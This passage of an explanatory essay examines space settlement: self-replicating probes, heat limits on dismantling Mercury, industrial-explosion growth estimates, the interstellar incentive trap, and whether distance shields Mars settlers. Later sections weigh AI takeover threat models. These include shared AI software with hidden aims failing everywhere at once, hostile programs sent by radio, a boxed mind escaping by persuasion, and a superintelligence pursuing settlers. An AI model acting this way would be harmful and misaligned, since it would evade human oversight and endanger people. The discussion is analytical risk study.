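The finished swarm would power launchers that fire self-replicating probes at other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, whereas in most earlier models settlers hop to a nearby star, build up an industry there and then hop again. Reaching a distant galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but needs little more energy, because the probe coasts most of the way. On arrival, each probe builds its own swarm and launches more probes at the surrounding stars.

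"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a weight of 30 grams for the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself. Its upper limit is Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, and its lower limit is a proposed molecular machine that would weigh less than a bacterium, though nobody knows how to build such a machine. The paper also considers acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Storing the replicator's instructions would add little weight, since all the data in the human world, as estimated in 2011, would fit into less than three grams at the density of DNA.

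Stopping the replicator is much harder than storing its instructions. Fixed launchers supply the speed at the start, but the probe has to carry its own rocket to slow down, and the rocket has to slow down the fuel it has not yet burned. The mass of fuel therefore grows exponentially:

Launch mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v) ÷ u)

Here v is the probe's speed and u is its exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light. With nuclear fission, u is about 0.04. Slowing 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a 31-tonne rocket, and slowing it from 80% would take one of about 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore switch to fusion or antimatter for the faster launches. They also consider a probe with no main rocket that is slowed by the expansion of the universe, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

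Dust could also destroy a probe. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would carry about that much energy. The plan is to send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, or two at the lower speeds, so that at least one should arrive.

The table gives their results. The last two columns show how long the swarm would need to power all the launches if it did nothing else.

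| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

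The preprint's title comes from the six hours in the fusion row, which is the time needed to power the launches. The preprint jokingly describes a future "President of the Solar System" asking everybody to turn off their virtual reality for that long. The probes would then travel for up to billions of years.

The 30-gram figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. An acorn grows in soil, air and water that other living things have prepared, while the replicator would have to start with bare rock. A 500-tonne replicator is about 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one, so launching it takes about 17 million times as much energy. Even then, no launch time exceeds 11,400 years, and a civilisation that has just taken a planet apart could probably wait that long. If the figure is badly wrong, expansion on this scale would take more than a human lifetime to launch but would still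 be possible.

Dust could be a bigger problem for the plan, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, at 99% of light speed, about 31 probes would need to leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the same formula gives about 700 trillion. They acknowledge that this much dust would make it hard to travel beyond our own small group of galaxies. The antimatter figures also assume that making the fuel takes little more energy than the fuel contains, which is far beyond what physicists can do today.

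None of these doubts affects travel within the solar system, and most of them matter much less for nearby stars. Armstrong and Sandberg also reverse the calculation to count the galaxies whose inhabitants could have reached us by now, and the result makes the absence of any sign of aliens more puzzling.

### How hot Mercury would get

Waste heat from the machines is a problem for the 31-year timetable. The preprint mentions the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but does not calculate how hot the machines would make the surface. The figures below are a rough check on that temperature and do not come from the preprint.

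Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Suppose the machines release heat equal to just a tenth of that at the surface during the four years when most of the planet leaves. That is about 1.4 × 10^21 watts, spread over a surface of 75 million square kilometres, or about 19 megawatts for every square metre. Mercury has almost no air, so the surface can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature:

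Power per square metre = 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

The surface would have to be at about 4,300 K to radiate 19 megawatts per square metre. Iron boils at about 3,100 K, and even tungsten melts at about 3,700 K, so the machines would vaporise long before they finished.

A tenth is also a generous assumption. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, so the machines use nine times as much for other things. If all of that became heat at the surface over the same four years, the surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

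Engineers could slow the project to keep the surface cooler. At 1,000 K, still hot enough to glow red, each square metre radiates only about 57 kilowatts. Getting rid of the original tenth would then take about 1,300 years. The true figure would be higher because the surface would shrink as the planet did.

Processing the material in orbit would help a lot. Factories there could spread their radiators over as much space as needed, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention a version in which an orbiting factory does this work. But the launchers would still heat the surface. If they wasted only 1% of the lifting energy, radiating the heat away at 1,000 K would take about 130 years. To finish in four years, they could waste no more than about 0.03%.

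The rock could also carry some of the heat away. A tenth of the lifting energy is about half a megajoule per kilogram of Mercury, which would warm each kilogram by 500 to 1,000 degrees. In principle, the launchers could throw the rock out hot and let it cool in space. But efficient launchers would probably use superconductors, which have to stay very cold, so firing red-hot rock through them would be difficult.

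A better reply might be to mine asteroids instead of Mercury. Asteroids have almost no gravity, so lifting material from them takes very little energy, and thousands of mines could spread their heat over a much larger area. The asteroids could also supply enough material if the collectors were thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. An iron film that thin, covering the same sphere, would weigh about a third as much as Ceres. The main drawback is that sunlight in the asteroid belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so each collector there would take longer to collect as much energy as was used to make it.

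The heat calculation therefore suggests that 31 years is too short to dismantle Mercury unless nearly all the waste heat goes elsewhere. It does not rule out a Dyson swarm in a few centuries, and an interplanetary civilisation could need far less than a full swarm. A billionth of the swarm, at the same one-third efficiency, would provide about 6,000 times as much power as humanity uses now.

### The industrial explosion

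Self-replicating factories would probably appear on Earth before anybody sent one to Mercury. A whole economy can also copy itself, since its factories make the parts for more factories, but it currently needs workers too, and the human population does not double every year. Several researchers expect AI to remove this limit, and they call the result an industrial explosion, a large and sustained increase in how fast industry grows.

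In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year. They attribute this to a tenfold improvement in efficiency and a 2.5-fold increase in the hardware that runs the systems. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so once AI research effort matches human effort, the total would start to grow much faster.

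Adding researchers speeds up technological progress less than proportionally, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers get in one another's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. In their conservative scenario, once AI catches up with people, research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

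Better technology would then produce robots that can do almost all physical work, including building more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even months. They also suggest that at peak growth it could double in days or weeks, because some living things copy themselves that quickly. *The Industrial Explosion*, an article by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also uses biology to estimate the limits on growth. One reader of the article objected to treating the speed of living things as an upper limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But bacteria divide quickly when spread thinly in warm food, whereas a mass of tiny machines on an airless rock would have trouble taking in material and getting rid of heat.

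In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead used US government tables that show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one has. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. He assumed no new technology beyond what replaces the workers.

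The table shows how the estimate changes as he adds more realistic costs, with factories running around the clock apart from breaks for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
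| Plus output that people consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots barely changes the result, because a $30,000 robot that works nearly all the time and replaces labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Consumption matters more, since anything people use up cannot help build the next factory.

In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the economy change its methods, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate of the doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. At those rates, 47 doublings would take 16 to 31 years, compared with 56 years if each doubling took 1.2 years and about a century if each took 2.2 years.

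Reaching these speeds would take a while. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

Economic theory also suggests that self-replication matters more for growth than invention. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of growth under AI, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not be enough to produce it alone.

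These results count against the builder claim, that only a superintelligence could build an interplanetary civilisation. Binder's economy needs machines only about as capable as human workers, and Freitas thought basic AI was enough for his probe. The timing claim is harder to refute, because Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to develop technology that transforms production again. The machines could easily become superintelligent before their factories spread far beyond the Earth.

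### What could slow the machines down

A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible, but had said very little about how likely it was. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine arguments against expecting growth about ten times faster than today's, including those based on regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

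Scarce materials would probably not slow growth much. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would have little effect on the economy. Oil is the exception, because growing the economy fourfold would use up most of what remains. The economy would then have to switch to solar or nuclear power, which he thinks would bring doubling times closer to two years than one. Rare metals might also be a problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although manufacturers would surely use less of them as the price rose.

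Factories in space would face different shortages. They could not burn oil or coal without bringing oxygen, so they would have to run on solar or nuclear power from the start. American industry also gets its air and water almost free and buys parts from all over the world. Binder's doubling times do not include the work of replacing any of this on Mercury, so they are probably too short for the first factories there.

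Chips might also be hard to produce fast enough. Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complicated and slow to build that money alone might not be enough to double their output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that builders can compensate for long delays by starting more factories at once, but he admitted that he had not investigated the question in detail. Chips would be an even bigger problem for a factory in space or a city on Mars.

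Robots are still fairly scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across the different types. A shortage of one part can limit production of the whole machine. Supplies of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times present production. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond.

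A more basic objection is that the necessary technology does not exist. Binder says today's AI systems are not close to doing everything a human worker can, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect rapid improvement, since controlling a robot is largely a software problem and AI is getting better at software. But many earlier forecasts about robots were wrong, and a robot that folds laundry well may still be far from able to repair a chip factory.

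Even a few jobs that only people can do would eventually stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everybody could move to those tasks. He thinks somebody would probably have automated them by then. That is reasonable for the Earth, where 20-fold growth would be extraordinary, but 20-fold growth is only about four doublings. For the economy to grow by a factor of 10^14, people could do no more than about one task in a hundred trillion.

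Physical experiments could also delay the machines, because faster thinking does not make metal wear out or chemicals react sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow some research, but argue that AI could design much better experiments, run simulations and get more out of old data. To allow for the delays, they raise their estimate of how much research effort must grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. The raised estimate is 10,000-fold, far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario. They also point out that overall progress can be fast even if some fields hardly move.

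Rapid progress in mathematics would not help much with building self-replicating factories in space, because it would not show whether a mining robot can survive for years on Mercury. Engineers would also need to check that faults do not build up as the factories copy themselves. If each copy takes a year, a fault that appears only in the fourth generation takes at least four years to find. Testing many factories at once would reveal more kinds of fault but would not make that one appear any sooner.

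## How quickly settlements could be overtaken, and whether distance protects them

If machines could multiply as fast as these estimates suggest, they might soon overtake people who had settled another world before superintelligence existed. The settlement would still disprove the timing claim, which is only about which comes first. But anyone who shares Vinge's sadness would take little comfort from that if machines took over the rest of the solar system a few decades later.

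Machines could overtake settlers by arriving in faster ships, or by sending designs and hostile programs by radio. Someone inside a settlement could also invent a superintelligence, in which case nothing would need to travel. The race between ships is the easiest case to calculate.

### Faster ships that leave later

In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when a crew should leave to avoid being overtaken. He described an "incentive trap", in which civilisations keep putting off the trip because travellers always expect a faster ship.

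A crew can decide when to leave by comparing the year spent waiting with the travel time it saves. If the best available speed grows by 1% a year, waiting one more year shortens a 1,000-year trip by about ten years, so waiting is worthwhile. The same wait shortens a 50-year trip by only six months. The best time to leave is when the trip would take 100 years, because waiting another year would then save about a year of travel. More generally, if speed grows at a rate r per year, the best time to leave is when the trip would take 1/r years.

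The trip gets shorter exponentially as the crew waits, so the length of the wait is:

Best wait = ln(r × trip time at today's speed) ÷ r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Voyager 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second. Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *How fast to the stars?* (2012) gives this speed as 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun each year, and Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 272,000 times that distance away. Voyager would take about 75,000 years to travel that far. The table applies the formula to this trip.

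| Growth in speed per year | Best wait | Trip | Total | Speed, share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 497 years | 71 years | 568 years | 6% |
| 4.7% | 174 years | 21 years | 195 years | 20% |
| 14% | 66 years | 7 years | 73 years | 59% |

Leaving too early delays arrival much more than leaving too late. At 4.7% growth, a crew that left after 100 years would take 680 years to get there. The crew that left in year 174 would pass them about two and a half years into its own trip, with almost nine-tenths of the slower crew's journey still ahead. A crew that waited an extra 20 years beyond that would arrive only about seven years after the earliest possible arrival date, and nobody would pass it on the way.

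Kennedy's own example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. According to Centauri Dreams, he started from a speed of 150 kilometres a second, at which the trip takes 12,000 years, and assumed that speed would double every century. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes him as saying that the best wait before leaving is about 635 years, after which the trip would take 145. The quoted passage also gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year, although a speed that doubles every century grows at only 0.7%. The 1.4% is probably growth in power, since speed rises with the square root of energy.

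Kennedy thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough in propulsion, because breakthroughs already contribute to the long-run growth rate. Some readers of Centauri Dreams disagreed. One expected the doubling time of technology to fall to about two years by 2025 and a few weeks by 2030, after which the Singularity would make prediction impossible. Spacecraft have not followed this schedule, and no later probe is leaving the solar system faster than Voyager 1. Kennedy replied that the calculation also works if growth accelerates. Another reader pointed out that engineers learn to make fast ships by building slow ones, so speeds will not increase if everyone waits.

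Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, replaced Kennedy's assumed growth rate with one calculated from historical speeds. A steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre a second, and Voyager 1 was moving 17,000 times as fast in 2015. That is 14 doublings in 211 years, or one every 15 years, a growth rate of 4.72% a year. At that rate, waiting for faster ships stops being worthwhile once a trip takes less than about 22 years, and ships would reach a fifth of the speed of light in 2191.

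The trend combines the speeds of locomotives, cars, aircraft and rockets, and Heller does not claim that it will continue. It already looks doubtful, because if speeds had doubled every 15 years since Voyager's launch, probes would now be leaving the solar system about ten times as fast as Voyager. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached roughly that speed, but only while falling past the Sun.

Ship speeds also cannot keep growing exponentially, because they cannot exceed the speed of light. A ship at 60% of light speed cannot double its speed, however much energy its builders have. Heller therefore assumed that energy grows exponentially instead, so that speed levels off as it approaches that of light. This correction hardly matters for Alpha Centauri, where the best speed for departure is still 19.6% of light speed. But if speed grew by more than about 24% a year, the best time to leave under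 the simple formula would be when the trip took less than 4.2 years, which would require travelling faster than light.

Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sails with lasers, aims for about 20% of light speed. Heller calculates that if it succeeds, nobody should wait any longer to send a sail to Alpha Centauri. For nine other bright star systems, up to 16.6 light-years away, the best wait is 25 years or less. But these sails would weigh about ten grams and fly straight past their targets. Settlers need to stop, and stopping even a 30-gram machine takes enormous rockets.

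### What superintelligence would do to the schedule

All these schedules assume that growth follows a predictable curve. Kennedy thought a sudden leap that would justify waiting was unlikely, but an intelligence explosion might produce one.

Suppose a crew leaves for the nearest star in the best possible year, travelling at 20% of light speed on a trip of 21 years. Five years later, a machine on Earth works out how to launch a probe at 99% of light speed and launches it immediately. The probe arrives 4.3 years after that, about 12 years ahead of the crew. The crew is safe from being overtaken by a new launch only in the last 4.2 years of the trip, when even light leaving Earth would arrive after them.

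Machines could catch up with a whole frontier of settlements almost as easily:

Catch-up time = head start × settlers' speed ÷ (machines' speed − settlers' speed)

If people spread outwards from Earth at 1% of light speed for 1,000 years, their furthest settlement would be ten light-years away. Machines that then left Earth at half the speed of light would reach the frontier in about 20 years. If the settlers had a 10,000-year head start, the machines would take about two centuries to catch up.

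The next table shows how long machines or people would take to cross much larger and smaller distances. The times leave out speeding up, slowing down and any stops.

| Speed | Earth to Neptune | Nearest star | Across the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 8.4 years | 75,000 years | 1.8 billion years |
| 1% of light speed | 17 days | 420 years | 10 million years |
| 20% | 21 hours | 21 years | 500,000 years |
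| 50% | 8 hours | 8.5 years | 200,000 years |
| 99% | 4.2 hours | 4.3 years | 101,000 years |

Inside the solar system, speeding up and slowing down would take up most of a trip. A ship that accelerated at 1 g, the rate at which objects fall on Earth, for half the trip and braked at the same rate for the rest could reach Mars in three or four days and Neptune in about 16. Nobody can build an engine that powerful now, but no law of physics rules it out. Such a ship could reach Mars in less than a week even if the settlers there had left decades earlier. Settlers at the far edge of the Galaxy would have at least 75,000 years before a ship from Earth could reach them.

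Newly arrived machines would not immediately be more powerful than the settlers, who would already have mines and factories. But the group whose machinery doubles faster will eventually have more of it. Suppose the settlers start with a million times as much machinery as the newcomers and double it every two years, while the newcomers double theirs every six months. The newcomers draw level after about 13 years. A city on Mars could probably see what was happening well before then, but might not be able to do anything about it.

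### Designs and hostile programs sent by radio

If the settlers already had computers and factories that follow instructions, a superintelligence could send instructions instead of a ship. A message from Earth reaches Mars within 22 minutes and the nearest star in 4.2 years. In the example above, a message would reach the frontier in about 10 years, compared with 20 years for fast ships.

Settlers might welcome the message, for example if their city imports its chips and medicines and the message contains a design for a small factory that makes both. Kennedy (2013) describes travellers whose technology stays as it was when they left, while their resources run down. Radio would let them keep up with new ideas, but they would still need equipment to use them. If that equipment included a general-purpose factory, one long message might be enough to turn a human settlement, with everyone's consent,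 into an outpost of a machine civilisation.

A hostile program could use the same route, but it would need to reach a computer that was listening and would run what it received. The settlers could make this difficult. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home connection, a terabyte of software takes 22 hours to arrive. At one kilobit a second it takes about 250 years, though the link could still carry about three pages of text a minute. It would be hard to send large programs to a settlement that exchanged only text with Earth over such a slow link.

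A narrow link would not be completely safe, because a ten-kilobyte virus would get through in 80 seconds. Text can also persuade people. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner escapes by giving the jailers useful advice, and a superintelligence on Earth could try the same thing in its messages to the settlers. They would have to distrust their best source of engineering knowledge, perhaps when they badly needed help.

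### Superintelligence invented in a settlement

Cutting the link altogether would not stop the settlers from building a superintelligence themselves. If each of n settlements has the same chance p of doing so over some period, and each settlement's result is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 settlements and a 1% chance each, this comes to 63%. With ten settlements it is just under 10%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. Similarly, if each settlement has a 99% chance of obeying a ban on superintelligence, the chance that all 100 obey is only about 37%. Vinge doubted that a ban would hold even on one planet, and a hundred settlements would be much harder to police.

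The formula probably exaggerates the danger, because the settlements' chances are not independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is too hard for any settlement to build, and a 10% chance that it is easy enough for each settlement to have a one-in-ten chance of success. The average chance for a single settlement is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that they all fail, however many try.

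Settlements that share a culture, a set of laws or a supply of chips would also tend to make the same choices. The 63% is therefore best read as the result if settlers choose independently, and that independence is one of the main reasons people give for leaving.

### More places for a disaster to begin

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, applies similar reasoning to disasters that nobody can defend against. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) quotes his point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

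Ord's example is vacuum collapse. Physicists cannot rule out that empty space is only temporarily stable, and that a sufficiently violent experiment might tip it into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so it would arrive without warning. If the chance of somebody triggering it were one in a trillion per settled system per century, a single planet could ignore the risk, but across 100 billion systems the chance would be about 9.5% per century.

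Ord also accepts that settlement reduces other risks. An asteroid can destroy one world but not ten at once, so a few extra worlds make a civilisation much safer. There should then be a best number of settlements. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in each century every settlement has a 10% chance of dying in a local disaster, independently of the others, and a 0.1% chance of starting a disaster that kills everybody everywhere.

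| Number of settlements | Chance that all die within a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third settlements, and by the hundredth almost all of that benefit is gone. Different figures would give a different best number of settlements. JordanStone thinks that number depends on questions nobody can answer yet, including how fast the values of isolated settlements drift apart and which of the dangers are real. JordanStone's estimate of the probability that such dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies "from 20% to 70% depending on the day".

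A hostile superintelligence belongs on this list only if settlements cannot defend themselves against it. If it could conquer every other world from wherever it began, the 63% would be roughly the chance of losing everything. But if a well-defended settlement could hold out, a hostile superintelligence invented on one world would be a local disaster, and extra settlements would help.

JordanStone suggests that superintelligences that all reach the same moral conclusions, or run the same software, might avoid reckless experiments. This would reduce the number of independent chances for a disaster. But such similarity would also give every world the same weaknesses, so a single virus or bad idea could cripple them all.

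### Musk's case for Mars as a refuge

In July 2026 Elon Musk argued that distance would help protect a city on Mars. According to a Russian report, *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* (2026), he said the voyage of about six months would act as a long quarantine against a pandemic. A computer virus or an AI attack could travel at the speed of light, but it would still take about 4 to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and he thought people might manage to stop it. He claimed that Mars would make the extinction of consciousness much less likely, not that it would remove every risk. He said his main reason for going was the inspiration of exploring space.

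Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, met Musk at a conference in 2012, according to Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023). Hassabis then visited SpaceX's factory, where Musk told him that Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Gizmodo Australia, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis said the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

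Accounts differ on what Musk did next. The New York Times says he was speechless and soon invested in DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel, in an interview that New Savanna (2025) reproduces, also says Musk went quiet, but that he took until 2024 to absorb the point. Thiel was retelling somebody else's conversation, so his account deserves less weight.

Both arguments are plausible, and which is right depends on how much a Mars settlement still needs from Earth, what software it runs and what the attacker can do.

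### A pandemic

Quarantine is the strongest part of Musk's case. Most infections would cause symptoms within six months, and the passengers could stay on board if anyone fell ill. The launch windows help even more, because if an outbreak started just after one had closed, the settlers would have about two years to learn about the disease before another ship could leave. Infections that cause no symptoms for years might still get through, but blood tests would catch many of them.

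The settlers would survive the disease, but if the pandemic killed enough people on Earth to stop launches, a settlement that imported its medicines and chips would begin to deteriorate. Becker argues in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* that residents of Musk's colony would depend on SpaceX for everything, even the air. Musk hopes that Mars can become self-sufficient in about 30 years, according to Minval Politika's *Маск предсказал мир, в котором роботов будет в десять раз больше*. Even on that schedule, it would not be a full refuge until the 2050s.

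Until then, a well-stocked island or a base in Antarctica could provide most of the same protection for far less money. Residents would have air to breathe and could eventually go home if their suppliers disappeared.

The six-month journey to Mars would also protect settlers much less from a deliberate attack than from an accidental outbreak. An intelligent enemy could hide a germ in a cargo delivery and wait, or send the germ's design to someone on Mars who had a laboratory and wanted to do harm.

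### An AI attack

The 4 to 20 minutes a signal takes to reach Mars protect settlers much less than they seem to, because a warning cannot travel faster than the attack. If a hostile program and a warning leave Earth together, they reach Mars together. The settlers gain time only if somebody on Earth notices the danger and sends a warning before the program transmits itself, and the time they gain is the interval between the two transmissions, regardless of the distance.

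The signal delay makes an attack harder to control from Earth. A human or machine intruder often has to try something, look at the result and try again. When Mars is nearest, each round trip takes about eight minutes, so a break-in of 1,000 steps would take at least five and a half days. When Mars is furthest, it would take about four weeks, and the settlers might notice. But an intruder capable of sending a program that makes its own decisions would need only one transmission. The delay would then protect the program from anyone on Earth who tried to stop it.

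Shared software could make even that step unnecessary. A city on Mars would probably use AI to run its air, water and power, and the obvious choice would be a system that people on Earth already trusted. If that system had a hidden fault or hidden aims, the copy on Mars would have them too, and it could fail in the same way on the same day without receiving any message. To avoid this, the settlers would need software with a different origin and their own experts to check it, which would be difficult for a city still learning to grow its own food. They could also keep an old, well-tested version and refuse all updates, but then its known faults would never be fixed.

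The hardest case for Musk is the one Hassabis raised, a superintelligence that can travel. Machines do not need food, air or a return trip, so getting to Mars would be much easier for them than for people. If the superintelligence regarded the settlers as a threat, perhaps because they might build a rival, it could send a few tonnes of equipment at the next launch window. It might equally leave them alone for years because it had more urgent things to do, but their survival would then depend on its priorities.

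Moving further away would gain refugees little time. If they fled at 20% of light speed with a ten-year lead, the catch-up formula gives about two and a half years before machines travelling at 99% could reach them. They might still escape by hiding, since a small, quiet ship would be hard to find in so much space. Only the expansion of the universe could put them permanently out of reach. JordanStone notes that civilisations which moved apart fast enough would eventually lose all contact, but that moving whole star systems this way would consume vast resources.

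Distance therefore protects settlers best against disasters that the AI itself doesn't survive. People might use AI to start a war or design a disease, or a powerful but badly designed system might wreck Earth's industry and stop working when the power failed. A self-sufficient Mars settlement could survive any of these. Distance would at best delay a superintelligence that kept running and tried to kill the settlers.

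Musk's more recent statements are harder to reconcile with the idea of Mars as a shelter from machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (October 2026) reported him as saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth, though he remained concerned about AI safety. If superintelligence travels to Mars with the settlers, or ahead of them, their safety depends far more on how it behaves than on their distance from Earth.

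In December he made a more modest proposal to put stores of knowledge on the Moon and Mars. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026) lists the disasters he had in mind as a natural cataclysm, a world war and uncontrolled AI. A store doesn't have to support a population, so engineers could build one long before a self-sufficient city. It would help only if somebody survived on Earth and could read it from there or get to the Moon to fetch it.

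### Whether settlement adds dangers of its own

Contrary to the refuge argument, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. One of his examples is that engineers who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. A society that mines the asteroid belt would have thousands to choose from. Natural impacts large enough to threaten civilisation happen perhaps once in several hundred thousand years, so even a small risk of deliberate ones would cancel the benefit of being able to deflect asteroids.

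One counterargument is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon, because it would usually take years to arrive, anyone with a good telescope could watch it coming, and the people it threatened could deflect it. This argument is weaker if Earth keeps no ships or telescopes of its own and only the miners have them.

Deudney also worries that settling space would weaken restraints on dangerous technology. A remote settlement would be a convenient place to build technology banned on Earth, and the many-settlements formula shows how quickly the chances of this could add up. Becker quotes a clause from the user agreement for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, that has customers agree that no Earth government has authority over Mars. He considers this a violation of international treaties. Whatever its legal force, the clause suggests that SpaceX would not be eager to enforce an Earth government's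 ban on AI research there.

Émile P. Torres, who doubts that people can live on Mars, also argues in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible. Torres expects settlers to divide into many civilisations, and eventually into different species, that would be too far apart for any common government. Each would have terrible weapons and know little about its neighbours' intentions, so it might be tempted to strike first for fear that they would.

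The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. JordanStone thinks physics probably favours the defender in space, and suggests surrounding star systems with debris to destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Even dust is dangerous at such speeds, so an attacker would have to protect every missile from it. Slower missiles would get through more easily but would give the defender decades to prepare. If that is right, the neighbours would have much less reason to strike first.

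The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space Colonization Remains the Only Long-Term Option for Humanity* (2019). He found the picture of endless mutual fear unpersuasive, and thought the greater danger was that people would take it seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. He must be right that staying on Earth is fatal in the very long run, since the brightening Sun will make it too hot for life in roughly a billion years. But there is still time to wait a few centuries and see whether the risks of settling space look any smaller.

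Only dangers that might arrive much sooner can justify hurrying, and Musk includes AI among them. But if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, a city that becomes self-sufficient in the 2050s will be too late to serve as a refuge from its arrival. If superintelligence takes a century or more, the city could be ready in time, but people would also have longer to make the machines safe on Earth, where eight billion people would still be living.

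## How signal delay limits a fast-thinking civilisation

Distance does little to protect settlers from a superintelligence, but it could cause serious trouble for a superintelligence trying to run an empire. A message from the Earth needs at least three minutes to reach Mars, whoever sends it. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's, those three minutes would feel like about two days. At a million times faster, they would feel like nearly six years. The general rule is:

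Experienced delay = speed-up × distance ÷ speed of light

The table shows how long a one-way message would seem to take.

| From the Earth to | At human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 67 seconds | 19 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days | 6 to 42 years |
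| Neptune | 4.2 hours | 6 months | 480 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |
| *Across the Galaxy, edge to edge* | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 100 billion years |

The figure of a million comes from Vinge's example of the fast-thinking prisoner, where he chose it only as an illustration. Keith Henson, an engineer and veteran campaigner for space settlement, gets the same number from hardware in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He treats the brain as a machine that takes about 200 steps a second, and a chip that takes 200 million, a million times as many, is slow by modern standards. The comparison is crude, because a brain does an enormous amount in parallel at each step, and nobody has yet run a human-like mind on a chip at any speed. A superintelligence might also think better than people without thinking faster, in which case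 the delays would hinder it no more than they hinder us.
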